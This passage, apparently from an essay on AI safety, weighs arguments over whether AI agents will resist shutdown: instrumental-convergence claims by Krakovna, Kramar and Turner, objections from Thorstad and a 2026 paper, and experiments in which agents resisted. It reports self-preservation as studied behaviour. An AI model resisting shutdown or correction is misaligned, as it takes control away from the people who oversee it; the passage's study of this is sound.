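Critics also dispute the theory behind the forecast. One common argument is that most of the goals an agent might have favour staying on. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. If a new situation offers one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, few of those goals will favour shutting down. Thorstad replies that training does carry over to new situations, just as a person who has learned not to steal garden snakes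 will probably not steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a similar argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues on the grounds that facts about most possible goals are little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave.

These objections weaken the claim that resistance is almost inevitable, but they do not show that it is unlikely. The experiments with blocked methods and unfinished tasks give some reason to expect more resistance as agents take on longer and more valuable work. Someone deciding whether to fund corrigibility research has to weigh that possibility against the cost of the research, including any safety tax. The wholesaler's losses from this year's agent can inform an estimate of future resistance, but they are not enough to make one.
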